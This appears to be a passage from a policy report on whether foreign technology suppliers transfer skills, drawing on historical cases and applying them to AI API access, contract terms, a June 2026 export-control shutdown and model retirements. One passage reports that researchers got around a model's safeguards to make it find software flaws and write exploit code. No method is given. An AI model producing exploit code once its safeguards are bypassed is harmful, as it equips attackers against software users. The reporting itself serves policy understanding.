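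If weak absorptive capacity causes enclaves, they should be rare in rich countries and shrink as local firms improve. If business networks cause them, enclaves should also form in rich places like Ontario, capable local firms should stay shut out, and introductions should help more than training.

There are two possible explanations for the finding that partly foreign firms buy more locally than wholly foreign ones. Samford and colleagues credit the local co-owner's contacts, while Saurav and Kuo report that wholly foreign firms may need more advanced inputs than local suppliers can make.

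Evidence on investors' motives is harder to reconcile with the network explanation. Samford and colleagues expect a company to build local ties when it wants to sell in the host country, because it needs to learn what customers there want. They cite German car and machinery firms that developed products with Chinese partners. But in a study that Saurav and Kuo review, suppliers gained most from investors who came to cut costs. Suppliers had low to moderate gains from investors who came for local customers, and none from those who came for natural resources.

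The two explanations are compatible if they apply at different stages. An investor has to notice a local firm before the firm's ability to learn (its absorptive capacity) can matter, and Samford and colleagues accept that it probably does matter after that. Paus and Gallagher also combine the two explanations in *The Missing Links between Foreign Investment and Development*, arguing that a country gets lasting benefits only if its firms can supply the investor and the investor has a strategic interest in buying from them. Either condition can fail without the other, and in Guadalajara, Mexico, the investors' interest failed first.

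### Guadalajara's electronics industry

Guadalajara seemed well placed to absorb foreign technology. Between the 1940s and the 1980s, while Mexico protected its manufacturers from imports, local firms learned to make electronics, partly through their ties with multinationals. By the early 1990s the city had close to fifty local electronics manufacturers, some of which designed their own computers. After Mexico, the United States and Canada signed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), foreign investment in electronics grew fivefold and exports quadrupled between 1994 and 2000. Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and others opened or expanded plants, and people began to call the city "Silicon Valley South".

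Zarsky and Gallagher (2008), in *FDI Spillovers and Sustainable Industrial Development*, interviewed company managers and officials and found that local firms had gained almost nothing from the foreign-owned plants. The plants imported over 95% of their components. Local firms supplied cardboard boxes, shipping labels, cables and wires, and took away the waste. Mexican-owned assemblers had bought up to 18% of their inputs from local suppliers, but those assemblers were disappearing. Of the 25 Mexican electronics firms that had survived to the end of 1997, 13 had closed by 2005.

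A change in the global industry was partly responsible. In the 1990s the famous brands were handing their manufacturing to contract manufacturers, which assemble products for others to sell. Mexican assemblers might have won some of this work, as Taiwanese firms had two decades earlier. Instead the brands invited the large American contract manufacturers they already used, such as Flextronics and Jabil Circuit, to set up in Guadalajara, and these companies brought their own global supply chains. Samford and colleagues add that the foreign firms came to dominate the local trade associations, which then lobbied for incentives for foreign investors and helped more foreign suppliers move in.

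Government policy also encouraged companies to buy parts abroad, because they could import them duty-free if they exported more than 65% of the finished product. An overvalued peso made imports even cheaper. A Mexican assembler that wanted the brands' business would have had to expand enormously, but interest rates were high and bank lending to firms had collapsed. In a survey by Mexico's central bank, 82% of firms said they had been unable to get credit between 1998 and 2003. Multinationals, by contrast, could raise money abroad or from their parent companies.

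The boom ended when the global industry slumped and China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). Between 2000 and 2003 the brands closed everything in Guadalajara except computer sales and service, and moved production to China and elsewhere in East Asia. Exports fell by 60%. Zarsky and Gallagher's 2008 paper puts the job losses at 60,000, while *Multinationals and the “Maquila Mindset” in Mexico’s Silicon Valley* (2007), a short article about their research, puts them at 20,000. The contract manufacturers stayed, and by June 2006 seven assembly plants employed about 41,000 people, compared with 47,000 before the crisis. The manufacturers had moved into more sophisticated products that required more skill, but they still had few connections with the rest of the economy.

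The boom built very little local capability, judging by what remained when the brands left. The brands' existing relationships better explain who got the work, and the shortage of credit explains why Mexican firms could not compete for it. Mexican firms' lack of knowledge is not a convincing explanation, because firms that design computers know enough to learn from a computer company.

However, foreign investors did not cause the whole decline. The number of local electronics firms in the city fell by 71% between 1985 and 1997, and much of that period came before NAFTA. Mexico had begun to open its economy in the 1980s, and some firms that had grown up behind import barriers may have been unable to compete without them.

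Foreign investment had a different effect on Mexico's car industry. Zarsky and Gallagher cite research finding that investment by the three big American carmakers in the 1980s helped Mexican parts suppliers adopt better technology and compete globally. The same three companies overlooked Canadian suppliers. The outcome therefore can't depend only on a country's general level of skill or only on a company's habits.

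### Soviet furnaces, with and without teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union sent China modern machinery, and experts to teach people how to use it. It did not manage to send both everywhere, which created an unusually clean test of whether equipment alone is enough. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 Chinese steel plants over four decades.

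The plants belonged to the 156 Projects, a programme that cost the equivalent of about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. Each plant was meant to copy a particular Soviet one and to receive machinery and training. Soviet experts were supposed to stay for three years on average. They taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and production planning, showed supervisors how to control quality, and trained technicians on the new machines.

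Almost everything arrived late because fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment and the interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Then the Chinese and Soviet governments fell out, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending machinery. By then, 98 steel plants had received equipment and training, 91 had received only equipment, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese machinery.

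Three plants show how arbitrary this could be. Planners intended Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan each to have a copy of a blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before they got to Tangshan. Clark, a scholar who visited in the early 1960s, found that Baotou had systematic quality control and made high-quality steel. Tangshan had the same modern equipment, but its workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapped an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan was still using its old furnaces.

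Giorcelli and Li compared the three groups of plants with a regression that, in simplified form, is

ln *Y* = plant effect + year effect + β(τ) × Equipment + γ(τ) × Know-how + error.

*Y* is a plant's steel output, and τ is the number of years since it received the Soviet transfer or was due to receive it. Equipment equals 1 for every plant that got Soviet machinery, and Know-how equals 1 for those that also got training. β measures the advantage of the machinery, and γ measures the additional advantage of training. The comparison is fair only if the plants would otherwise have developed alike. Before the transfers, they had similar output, productivity and workforces, and their output was following similar trends.

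Equipment alone gave a temporary advantage. Plants that received only equipment did no better than plants without it for the first two years. After seven years they produced 12% more steel, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. The effect of training grew. Plants that received both equipment and training produced 7.9% more than plants with equipment alone after two years, 19.1% more after 20 years and 48.7% more after 40 years. Productivity followed a similar pattern.

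The trained plants outperformed the equipment-only plants because they could improve and replace the Soviet technology they had received. China had little contact with foreign suppliers in the 1960s and 1970s, yet the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and adopted modern machinery when the Soviet equipment became obsolete. When China began to open up in 1978, the trained plants relied much less on Western equipment than the equipment-only plants did, and exported more high-quality steel. Skills also spread from the trained plants to their suppliers and customers, which became more productive. The suppliers and customers of the equipment-only plants saw no such gains.

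This is strong evidence about dependence, because the supplier did leave. But no plant received training without equipment, so the study cannot show what training alone would have done. The plants also sold to a state that badly wanted steel, rather than having to survive in an open market, and all of them were still open and state-owned in 2000. Giorcelli and Li cite research that found long-run harm to the areas that hosted the projects, because those areas became too specialised.

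### China's compulsory car partnerships

Three decades later China tried to learn from foreign carmakers by requiring them to work with Chinese ones, but at first this failed. American Motors formed the first car joint venture with a Beijing company in 1983, and Volkswagen formed one in Shanghai the next year. The government wanted technology, but the foreign companies mainly wanted to avoid a tariff of around 250%. They shipped in kits of parts for Chinese workers to assemble, and little technology changed hands.

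In 1994, the government banned kit assembly, required joint ventures to set up research centres and use local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50%. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) examines what the Chinese partners learned. It uses annual surveys of car buyers from 2001 to 2014, which recorded faults and satisfaction in 19 categories, such as engine, seats and fuel economy.

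Their method relies on foreign carmakers being good at different things. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) made cars that used little fuel. If Chinese firms learn from their partners, Brilliance's own cars should be relatively strong on engines and FAW's relatively strong on fuel economy. Bai and colleagues removed each model's overall quality and the general trend for its type of car, then compared the strengths and weaknesses that remained. Otherwise, a Chinese firm that made better cars overall could look as though it had learned from its partner.

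The Chinese firms' cars resembled their partners' cars, but only modestly. Where a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher in some category, its Chinese partner's own models of the same type scored an estimated 0.098 standard deviations higher than other Chinese models. Bai and colleagues estimate that these partnerships account for 8.3% of the improvement in the Chinese partners' cars. In 2001 those cars had 498 faults per 100 vehicles, 319 more than the joint-venture average of 179 over the whole period. Multiplying that gap by 0.098 gives 31 fewer faults, out of a total reduction of 375.

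Most of the improvement therefore came from something else. Chinese firms with no foreign partner also improved, from 348 faults per 100 vehicles in 2001–2003 to 133 in 2014. They may have learned from the foreign carmakers too, for instance by hiring their workers, but the method doesn't count benefits that partners and non-partners shared equally. The 8.3% is what a firm gained from having its own foreign partner, so it could understate the effect of the whole policy. The study doesn't show what would have happened if China had let foreign carmakers in without conditions.

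Much of the learning seems to have come through workers changing jobs. Bai and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to track workers who left joint ventures for Chinese firms, and found that 27% went to the venture's own Chinese partner, compared with the 9% expected if they had moved at random. These extra moves could account for about 34% of the learning between partners, and shared parts suppliers for another 14%. Both figures are only suggestive, because the data are incomplete and firms that were already similar might exchange more workers. Patents played almost no part, as only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers and licences in the Chinese car industry came from a joint venture.

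The learning was also slow. Partners' cars were most alike when the partnership had lasted more than ten years.

### What small, poor countries cannot copy

Korean companies learned with less foreign ownership. They bought licences for foreign designs and took foreign products apart to see how they worked. A licence transfers a particular technology directly, but Zarsky and Gallagher point out that foreign investment may not. Companies can take products apart without permission, but they need engineers who can understand what they find. *Multinationals and the “Maquila Mindset”* credits Korea, Taiwan, China and Brazil with training workers and managers, paying for research and making sure domestic firms could borrow. These governments also bargained with access to their home markets, while Mexico concentrated on exports.

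Small, poor countries lack that bargaining tool above all. Foreign carmakers accepted China's terms because they wanted Chinese customers, who bought 24.7 million new passenger vehicles in 2017, about a third of the world's total. If a country with a few thousand car buyers demanded half of the business and a research centre, most carmakers would not come. Its position with an AI company is probably similar, because its whole government may be a smaller customer than one large foreign bank.

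Trade rules add another obstacle. Bai and colleagues explain that the WTO prohibits governments from explicitly demanding technology in return for market access. China worked around this by limiting foreign ownership, which put foreign companies into partnerships without openly ordering them to share technology. Samford and colleagues note that WTO rules also limit governments' power to require investors to buy local parts or form joint ventures.

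Even an indirect demand can provoke retaliation. The United States cited China's policy when it put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods in 2018, and China lifted its cap on foreign ownership of carmakers in 2022. A small exporter could not easily survive a dispute like that.

Small countries have had some success without a large market. Multinationals produced about three-quarters of Singapore's manufacturing output, according to a study that Zarsky and Gallagher cite, and its electronics industry developed a dense network of local suppliers. The government had spent heavily on education, infrastructure and research. The World Economic Forum's *How to encourage foreign investment* (2015) describes a training programme that Costa Rica's national technology institute and Intel designed together for workers, supervisors, engineers and managers.

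Costa Rica's results are mixed. Paus and Gallagher concluded that neither Costa Rica nor Mexico had gained lasting benefits from high-tech investment, and blamed market failures, government inaction and changes in company strategy. Costa Rica has since done well in medical devices, which made up 37% of its exports in 2022. *Enables and Bottlenecks to Upgrading along the Medical Device Global Value Chain* attributes this partly to specialised training and partly to the investment agency's efforts to identify key suppliers. Export figures don't measure how much of the skill is in local firms, but training and supplier identification address both causes of enclaves, and neither requires a large home market.

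They do require a government that can run them well for years. Costa Rica also started with political stability and a well-educated workforce. Many of the countries that AI benefit sharing is supposed to help have neither a large market nor these advantages, so they depend more on what the supplier is willing to offer.

### Four questions to ask about an AI arrangement

This history suggests four questions that a government can ask before it signs an agreement with an AI supplier.

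- *Are local people suppliers, or only buyers?* Suppliers have gained more reliably than buyers, and a ministry that rents a model is only a buyer. Local people become suppliers if they build software on the model, test it or prepare specialised data for it, and are paid for the result. The type of work matters too. Guadalajara's firms learned little from supplying cardboard boxes, and a clinic that hands over raw scans may learn just as little. A good sign is that local teams can sell the same skill to somebody else.

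- *Is the gap small enough to learn across?* The relevant gap is between what people can do now and the next thing they are trying to do. A university team that already runs its own servers could probably learn to run an open-weight model. A ministry with no programmers could not, however generous the licence. The distance to a frontier company's laboratory matters much less, because hardly any country is trying to cover it in one step.

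- *Does know-how come with the equipment?* Tangshan had a modern furnace and produced scrap. A country could have the same experience with a shipment of chips or a downloaded model. The Soviet experts planned to spend years inside the plants, teaching the principles as well as the controls, and a two-day workshop is not comparable. A government should ask whether its own engineers will be able to find faults, make changes and choose a replacement when the equipment becomes obsolete.

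- *Can staff leave and take their skills with them?* In China's car industry, workers who changed jobs probably carried much of the knowledge. That requires jobs worth learning from, local employers who want the skills, and contracts that let people move. Zarsky and Gallagher found that assembly workers in electronics repeat standard tasks and get little further training, so they have little to take with them. The AI equivalent might be someone who labels images all day to a foreign company's instructions.

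### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Most of this evidence concerns foreign companies with a factory, a payroll and a purchasing department in the host country. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may have none of these, in which case no local firm supplies it and no local worker can leave it to join a competitor. API access then offers even less than an enclave, which at least hires people. Buying access is more like importing a machine, so the evidence on buyers is the better guide, although it is weaker. The evidence on factories applies more directly to foreign-owned data centres, which hire and buy a little locally.

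The lack of a local operation also removes a barrier. Guadalajara's assemblers needed a contract from Hewlett-Packard or IBM, which gave the work to firms they knew. A programmer in a country that an AI company serves can usually open an account and start building without an introduction. Samford and colleagues' argument therefore has little bearing on who can use a model, though it may still explain who gets contracts to install one in a ministry or fit out a data centre.

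A more fundamental difference is that a model can explain things. When the Soviet Union supplied blast furnaces, it had to send experts to teach metallurgy and find interpreters for them. A good model can teach programming, find a fault in a user's code or describe how to install a different model, in many languages and at any hour. Some know-how may therefore arrive with the product, even if the supplier never sends anyone. This could make a wide gap easier to cross than it was in steel or cars.

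Prior knowledge still matters when people use an AI model. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that people need some grounding to ask useful questions and recognise a poor answer, and that they learn by working hard at problems. A model can do far more of that work for them than a furnace or a visiting engineer could. It also cannot pass on what its developer keeps secret, such as the details of its training.

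AI also moves faster. Chinese carmakers resembled their partners most after more than a decade, and the benefits of Soviet training were still growing after 40 years, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. Skills tied to one company's product may lose their value before they spread, whereas an engineer who understands how to test, secure and adapt models in general can apply that knowledge to the next one.

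## Access through an API

A ministry that rents a model through an API receives the model's answers but not a copy of the model. Local people can learn to use the model and build products around it, but they get no practice running or training one. If the supplier cuts off access, they keep only what they have built themselves.

### What crosses the border

Suppose a company in Malawi offers farming advice by text message, and a farmer asks why her maize leaves have turned yellow. The company's software finds the relevant pages of a local planting guide, adds them to her question, and sends everything over the internet to the supplier of a foreign model, with an account key and the model's name. The supplier's computers check the key, screen the request for dangerous content, run the text through the model and send back a reply. The supplier charges for every token it receives or sends. The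 model normally stores nothing about the farmer, so if she asks a second question, the software has to send the first one again along with it.

Only text and money cross the border. The supplier keeps the weights (the trained parameters), the training methods and the software that runs the model. It also decides what to charge, which countries to serve, which requests to block and when to retire the model.

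The supplier may also keep a record of what people ask. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reserves the right in its *Service Specific Terms* to store and review requests and replies for certain "Covered Models", even if it has promised a customer not to store them. It required 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A health ministry that chose a supplier because it would not store patients' questions could lose that protection by moving to the newest model.

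Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit the company from training models on business customers' content. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its services agreement, but customers can agree to let it train on their content.

### What a local team can learn and own

Running their service teaches the Malawian developers which questions farmers ask, in which languages, and what farmers do when the advice is wrong. The developers own their customer list, their notes on local crops and the software that decides what to send to the model. If they write that software to work with any model, they can change supplier without rebuilding the rest of the service.

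The developers' most useful possession may be an evaluation set, a collection of test questions with a way to score the answers. They might gather 500 real questions in Chichewa, ask agronomists to write good answers, and note which mistakes would ruin a farmer's crop. They could then test a new model overnight and might find that it is better on fertiliser but worse on pests. A team without an evaluation set has to rely on the supplier's claims or a few impressions, and it will hesitate to switch because it can't tell what might break.

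All of this counts as the use level of capability and part of the adapt level. Some suppliers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. But Anthropic permits this only within its own fine-tuning service, so the customer never gets a copy of the altered model. The customer keeps its examples, and could later adapt an open-weight model with the ones its own staff wrote.

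If the supplier left, the Malawian team would lose only its model, while a firm that had just written a page of instructions for the model and designed a logo would have almost nothing left. Both count as API customers, so the number of customers in a country is a poor guide to how much people there have learned.

### What customers agree not to do

Korean manufacturers learned partly by taking foreign products apart. API customers can't do this because they never receive the model itself, and both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid reverse engineering. The closest substitute is distillation, in which developers train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. This use of the outputs would teach customers the most about building models. Customers own the outputs, but both companies forbid using them to train competing models.

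These are the companies' standard terms, with OpenAI's in the version of May 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Competing with the supplier | No competing products or services, including AI models | No use of outputs to develop competing AI models, with narrow exceptions |
| Price changes take effect | 30 days after posting, or when the customer gets notice if that is sooner | 14 days after posting |
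| Ending the contract without cause | Supplier can, with 30 days' notice | Supplier can decline to renew, with 30 days' notice |
| If the law forbids the service | Supplier can suspend or end it immediately | Supplier can suspend it |
| Usual limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Disputes, for most customers outside Europe | Arbitration in San Francisco | Arbitration in San Francisco, remotely or in an agreed place |

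Anthropic's ban on competition is the wider of the two because it covers products as well as models. Anthropic sells tools for programmers, so a local company that used Claude to power its own programming assistant might wonder whether it was breaking the contract. The ban could also cover more products as Anthropic enters new markets.

OpenAI's exceptions are narrow. A court could use OpenAI's outputs to train a small model that sorts cases by subject, if it kept the model in-house. An aid programme would want public bodies to share such tools, but a court that gave its model to other courts would lose the exception and might have to show that the model did not compete with OpenAI's products.

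Governments will also find it hard to tax these suppliers through their customers. If the law requires a customer to withhold tax from its payments, both companies make the customer cover the difference. With a 10% withholding tax, a firm with a $100 bill has to spend about $111 so that the supplier still receives $100. A large government might negotiate better terms, but a small ministry that signs up online will probably have to accept these.

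### Buyers who also sell

API customers are buyers, and local firms that buy from multinationals have gained much less from them than local firms that supply them. General-purpose software might be an exception, because a programmer can use a computer or a language model to make products that its inventor never thought of, while a bottling machine can only fill bottles.

India's software industry looks like a counterexample. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) learned on foreign computers and operating systems. They sent programmers to work in clients' offices abroad, gradually moved more of the work to India, and helped create one of the country's largest export industries. They did this even though India could not have built the computers they learned on.

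However, the Indian firms also sold services to foreign companies other than the ones they bought computers from. Those customers' managers set specifications and complained about mistakes, as the carmakers did with the Czech castings firm. India also had plenty of English-speaking engineers. India's example suggests that buying general-purpose technology can build capability when the buyer uses it to do demanding work for somebody else.

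Indian firms also owned or controlled much of the technology they learned on. IBM left India in 1978 rather than give up majority ownership of its business there, but its computers stayed, and engineers at CMC, a state-owned company, took over their maintenance. Customers who use an AI model through an API don't have a copy of it, so they couldn't keep it running if the supplier left.

TCS is now both a buyer and a seller again, whereas a ministry that uses Claude to answer letters is only a buyer. Under a partnership that Anthropic announced, TCS will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build Claude-based products for banks, hospitals and governments.

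There is some evidence that APIs help people in poorer countries get started. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model (one that its developer does not release for download) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A country's wealth was strongly related to its use of open-weight models but only weakly related to its use of closed ones. Dong and colleagues point out that a paid API requires no local investment in computing. But use of closed models was still heavily concentrated in certain institutions, and publishing a paper is different from building a business. Neither this study nor India's history shows how API access affects the productivity of local firms.

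### The shutdown of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. It limited access to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. European governments wanted the model for cyber defence, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could test it, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

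Anthropic then extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. They lost it less than two weeks later, as Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) recount in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

Anthropic released a new model in two versions on 9 June. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's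 top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than at hardware.

The government's letter did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, anyone who used Fable 5 for this kind of work had a good substitute.

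Other Claude models stayed available, except for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired on 15 June. This retirement had been planned and was unrelated to the directive. The software company Make had warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automated task that relied on either model would fail after that date.

On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the shutdown at 18 days.

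When customers regained access, Anthropic had added a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

OpenAI's customers also faced a delay that month. The company launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

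Foreign customers still have little assurance that a shutdown won't happen again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments include cooperating with the government on future models and reporting malicious activity to it. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reports that officials had begun choosing which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

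In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for releasing frontier models, but it was still keeping the framework secret in October. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models when the controls ended, but did not promise foreign customers continued access.

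The shutdown probably did limited damage, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few organisations could have built anything important on it. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no contractual remedy. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would do far more harm, and customers would be no better protected.

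### Estimating exposure

A ministry can make a rough estimate of what this risk costs it:

yearly exposure = *p* × (*v* × *m* + *s*)

Here *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *v* is the value the ministry loses each month by using its fallback, *m* is the number of months without access, and *s* is the cost of switching.

For example, a system might save a ministry $500,000 of work a month and have a 10% chance each year of a shutdown as long as the one in June, which lasted 0.6 months. The 10% is illustrative, because one shutdown isn't enough to estimate a rate.

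Suppose first that the ministry has a close fallback. Another model does the job 95% as well, so the ministry loses $25,000 a month, and its software can move for $40,000:

0.1 × ($25,000 × 0.6 + $40,000) = $5,500 a year.

Now suppose that it has no close fallback. The best alternative does only a fifth of the work, so the ministry loses $400,000 a month, and it would have to spend $600,000 on rewriting software and retraining staff:

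0.1 × ($400,000 × 0.6 + $600,000) = $84,000 a year.

The ministry in the second case could reasonably spend up to $78,500 a year to move to the first. If the shutdown lasted six months, the two figures would be $19,000 and $300,000. With a close fallback and a short shutdown, most of the loss comes from switching, so rehearsing the switch may be worth more than finding a slightly better second model.

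Switching models can take more work than it seems. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every tool that might call the suspended models, directly or indirectly. Some software moves automatically to a supplier's latest model, so a company might have been using Fable 5 without deciding to. Before moving to another model, a company might also need to check its promises to customers, its rules on handling data and its regulator's requirements.

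A fallback is also useful only if it remains available when the first model does not. Using two American suppliers gives good protection against the failure of one company but much less against US government restrictions, which hit both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. A Chinese API would avoid those restrictions but could face Chinese ones. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both the United States and China as tightening control over frontier models.

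The formula also treats a small chance of disaster like a small, regular expense. A tax office can recover from a bad year, but a hospital that can't treat patients during a shutdown should consider the worst case as well as the average. If every ministry in a country relies on the same supplier, a shutdown will leave them all looking for a replacement at the same time.

### Chokepoints and the frontier premium

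*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains how a state can turn other countries' reliance into power. Many global networks run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions and American pressure.

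An API gives a state both kinds of power, because the supplier can see its customers' requests and disable their accounts, and the state can give the supplier orders. But a model is easier to replace than SWIFT. A bank can't leave SWIFT on its own because it needs the payment network that other banks use, while a ministry can change models even if nobody else does. AI hubs exist mainly because frontier models are expensive to build, so a hub's power depends on how much better its models are than the alternatives.

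Winter-Levy and colleagues call that difference the "frontier premium", and they count open-source models among the alternatives. They combine the premium with the speed of progress to define four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Access to huge amounts of compute keeps a few companies ahead, those companies learn to prevent distillation, and the United States has the means and motive to restrict its best systems. Allied governments might negotiate some access, but the public would get much less.

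The premium is *v* in the exposure formula, the monthly value lost by using the fallback. Because progress is rapid, a fallback that is close today may be far behind in a year. The premium also varies by task. In tests by the British and American governments that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the best closed models gained full control in about 20 of 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the open-weight Kimi K3 never did. A government might badly miss a frontier model when defending its networks against the best attackers, but probably not when answering questions about vehicle licences.

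Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to find something in the AI supply chain that the United States needs, so that it will hesitate to cut them off. They think this would help in almost every scenario. This advice makes sense for the middle powers they are writing about, but most poor countries lack that leverage, so lowering *v* and *s* is more realistic for them than lowering *p*.

### GPS, Galileo and the cost of losing customers

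Europe faced a similar problem with satellite navigation. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately limited the accuracy of the civilian signal to about 100 metres. European governments worried about their transport and emergency services depending on a system run by a foreign military. In 2002 they agreed to build their own, Galileo, which cost more than €10 billion and did not begin services until December 2016.

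Galileo gives Europe a fallback if GPS fails, and GPS does the same for Galileo. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, receivers that could use both systems carried on with GPS. Anyone with a suitable receiver can use Galileo's open signal for free, including people in countries that paid nothing for the system.

The comparison is less encouraging for a government that wants to build its own frontier model. A navigation satellite does the same job for years, while a frontier model needs replacing within months, so a model that took 14 years to arrive would be useless as a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by two to three and a half times a year. The free second signal is the part of the precedent that poor countries can use, and its nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model that somebody else has paid to train.

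Galileo also supports an argument that cut-offs are less likely than they seem. A supplier that cuts off some customers gives them and its other customers a reason to leave. Marks argues in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that policies that look like American strength may push middle powers to escape. After the June shutdown, some European lawmakers talked about an American "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI. If enough customers leave, the United States loses their money and its influence over them.

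The risk of losing foreign customers is a good reason to expect AI companies to resist cut-offs, and Anthropic did object publicly to the order. It is a weaker reason to expect a government to hold back, because a government does not directly lose the sales and may care more about security. The United States lifted the controls after 18 days, but it cited Anthropic's new commitments, not the risk of losing foreign customers.

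Small countries have even less protection, because few suppliers would notice the loss of their business. In June they were partly protected by accident, because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. American companies lost access too, so they had good reason to want it back. If suppliers learn to verify nationality, a government could cut off foreigners, or a single country, without inconveniencing its own voters.

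### Price changes and retired models

Most API customers will never face an export ban, but nearly all of them will have to deal with new prices and retired models.

So far, prices have mostly fallen. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $5 for GPT-4o, a better model on most tests, in May 2024. That may not continue. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that most frontier AI companies carry more debt relative to income than would be acceptable in almost any other industry, and at some point investors will want profits. A customer that can switch easily has some protection against a price rise, but one that has tied its records and software to a single supplier has only the two to four weeks' notice in the standard terms, or possibly less from Anthropic. Customers who pay in dollars also pay more when their own currency falls against the dollar.

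Retirement is much more predictable. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic explains that keeping old models available is costly and complex. It has promised to preserve their weights, but that does not keep a customer's software working. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired. An earlier version of the page promised at least six months. Claude Opus 4 was retired about 13 months after its release. OpenAI told customers in a *Deprecation notice* (2026) that it would shut down a batch of older models over the following three to six months.

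When a supplier retires a model, the replacement is usually better, so the user's main loss is the cost of moving. But retirements force a move about once a year, while cut-offs are rare. In the example with a close fallback, moving to a competitor's model costs $40,000. If moving to the same supplier's next model costs half that, the ministry spends $20,000 a year on retirements, more than three times its expected loss from cut-offs.

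Retirement is a bigger problem for users who need the same model to get the same results. Researchers need it to repeat an experiment, and a hospital may need the version it tested for safety. Of the papers in Dong and colleagues' survey that used the three big companies' closed models, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its supplier had retired or scheduled for retirement by June 2026. About a third had used a model that the supplier had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

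Dong and colleagues also found that only 14% of mentions of closed models identified the exact version. For the rest, anyone checking the results has to guess which version produced them. A ministry can avoid this at almost no cost by recording the version it tested and rerunning its evaluation set before each change of model.

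## Whether using AI builds users' skills

When a supplier withdraws a model, its customers keep what their own people have learned from using it. Randomised trials seem to disagree about how much people learn from AI, partly because they measure different things:

- *Assisted work*: people do a task better while the tool is available.
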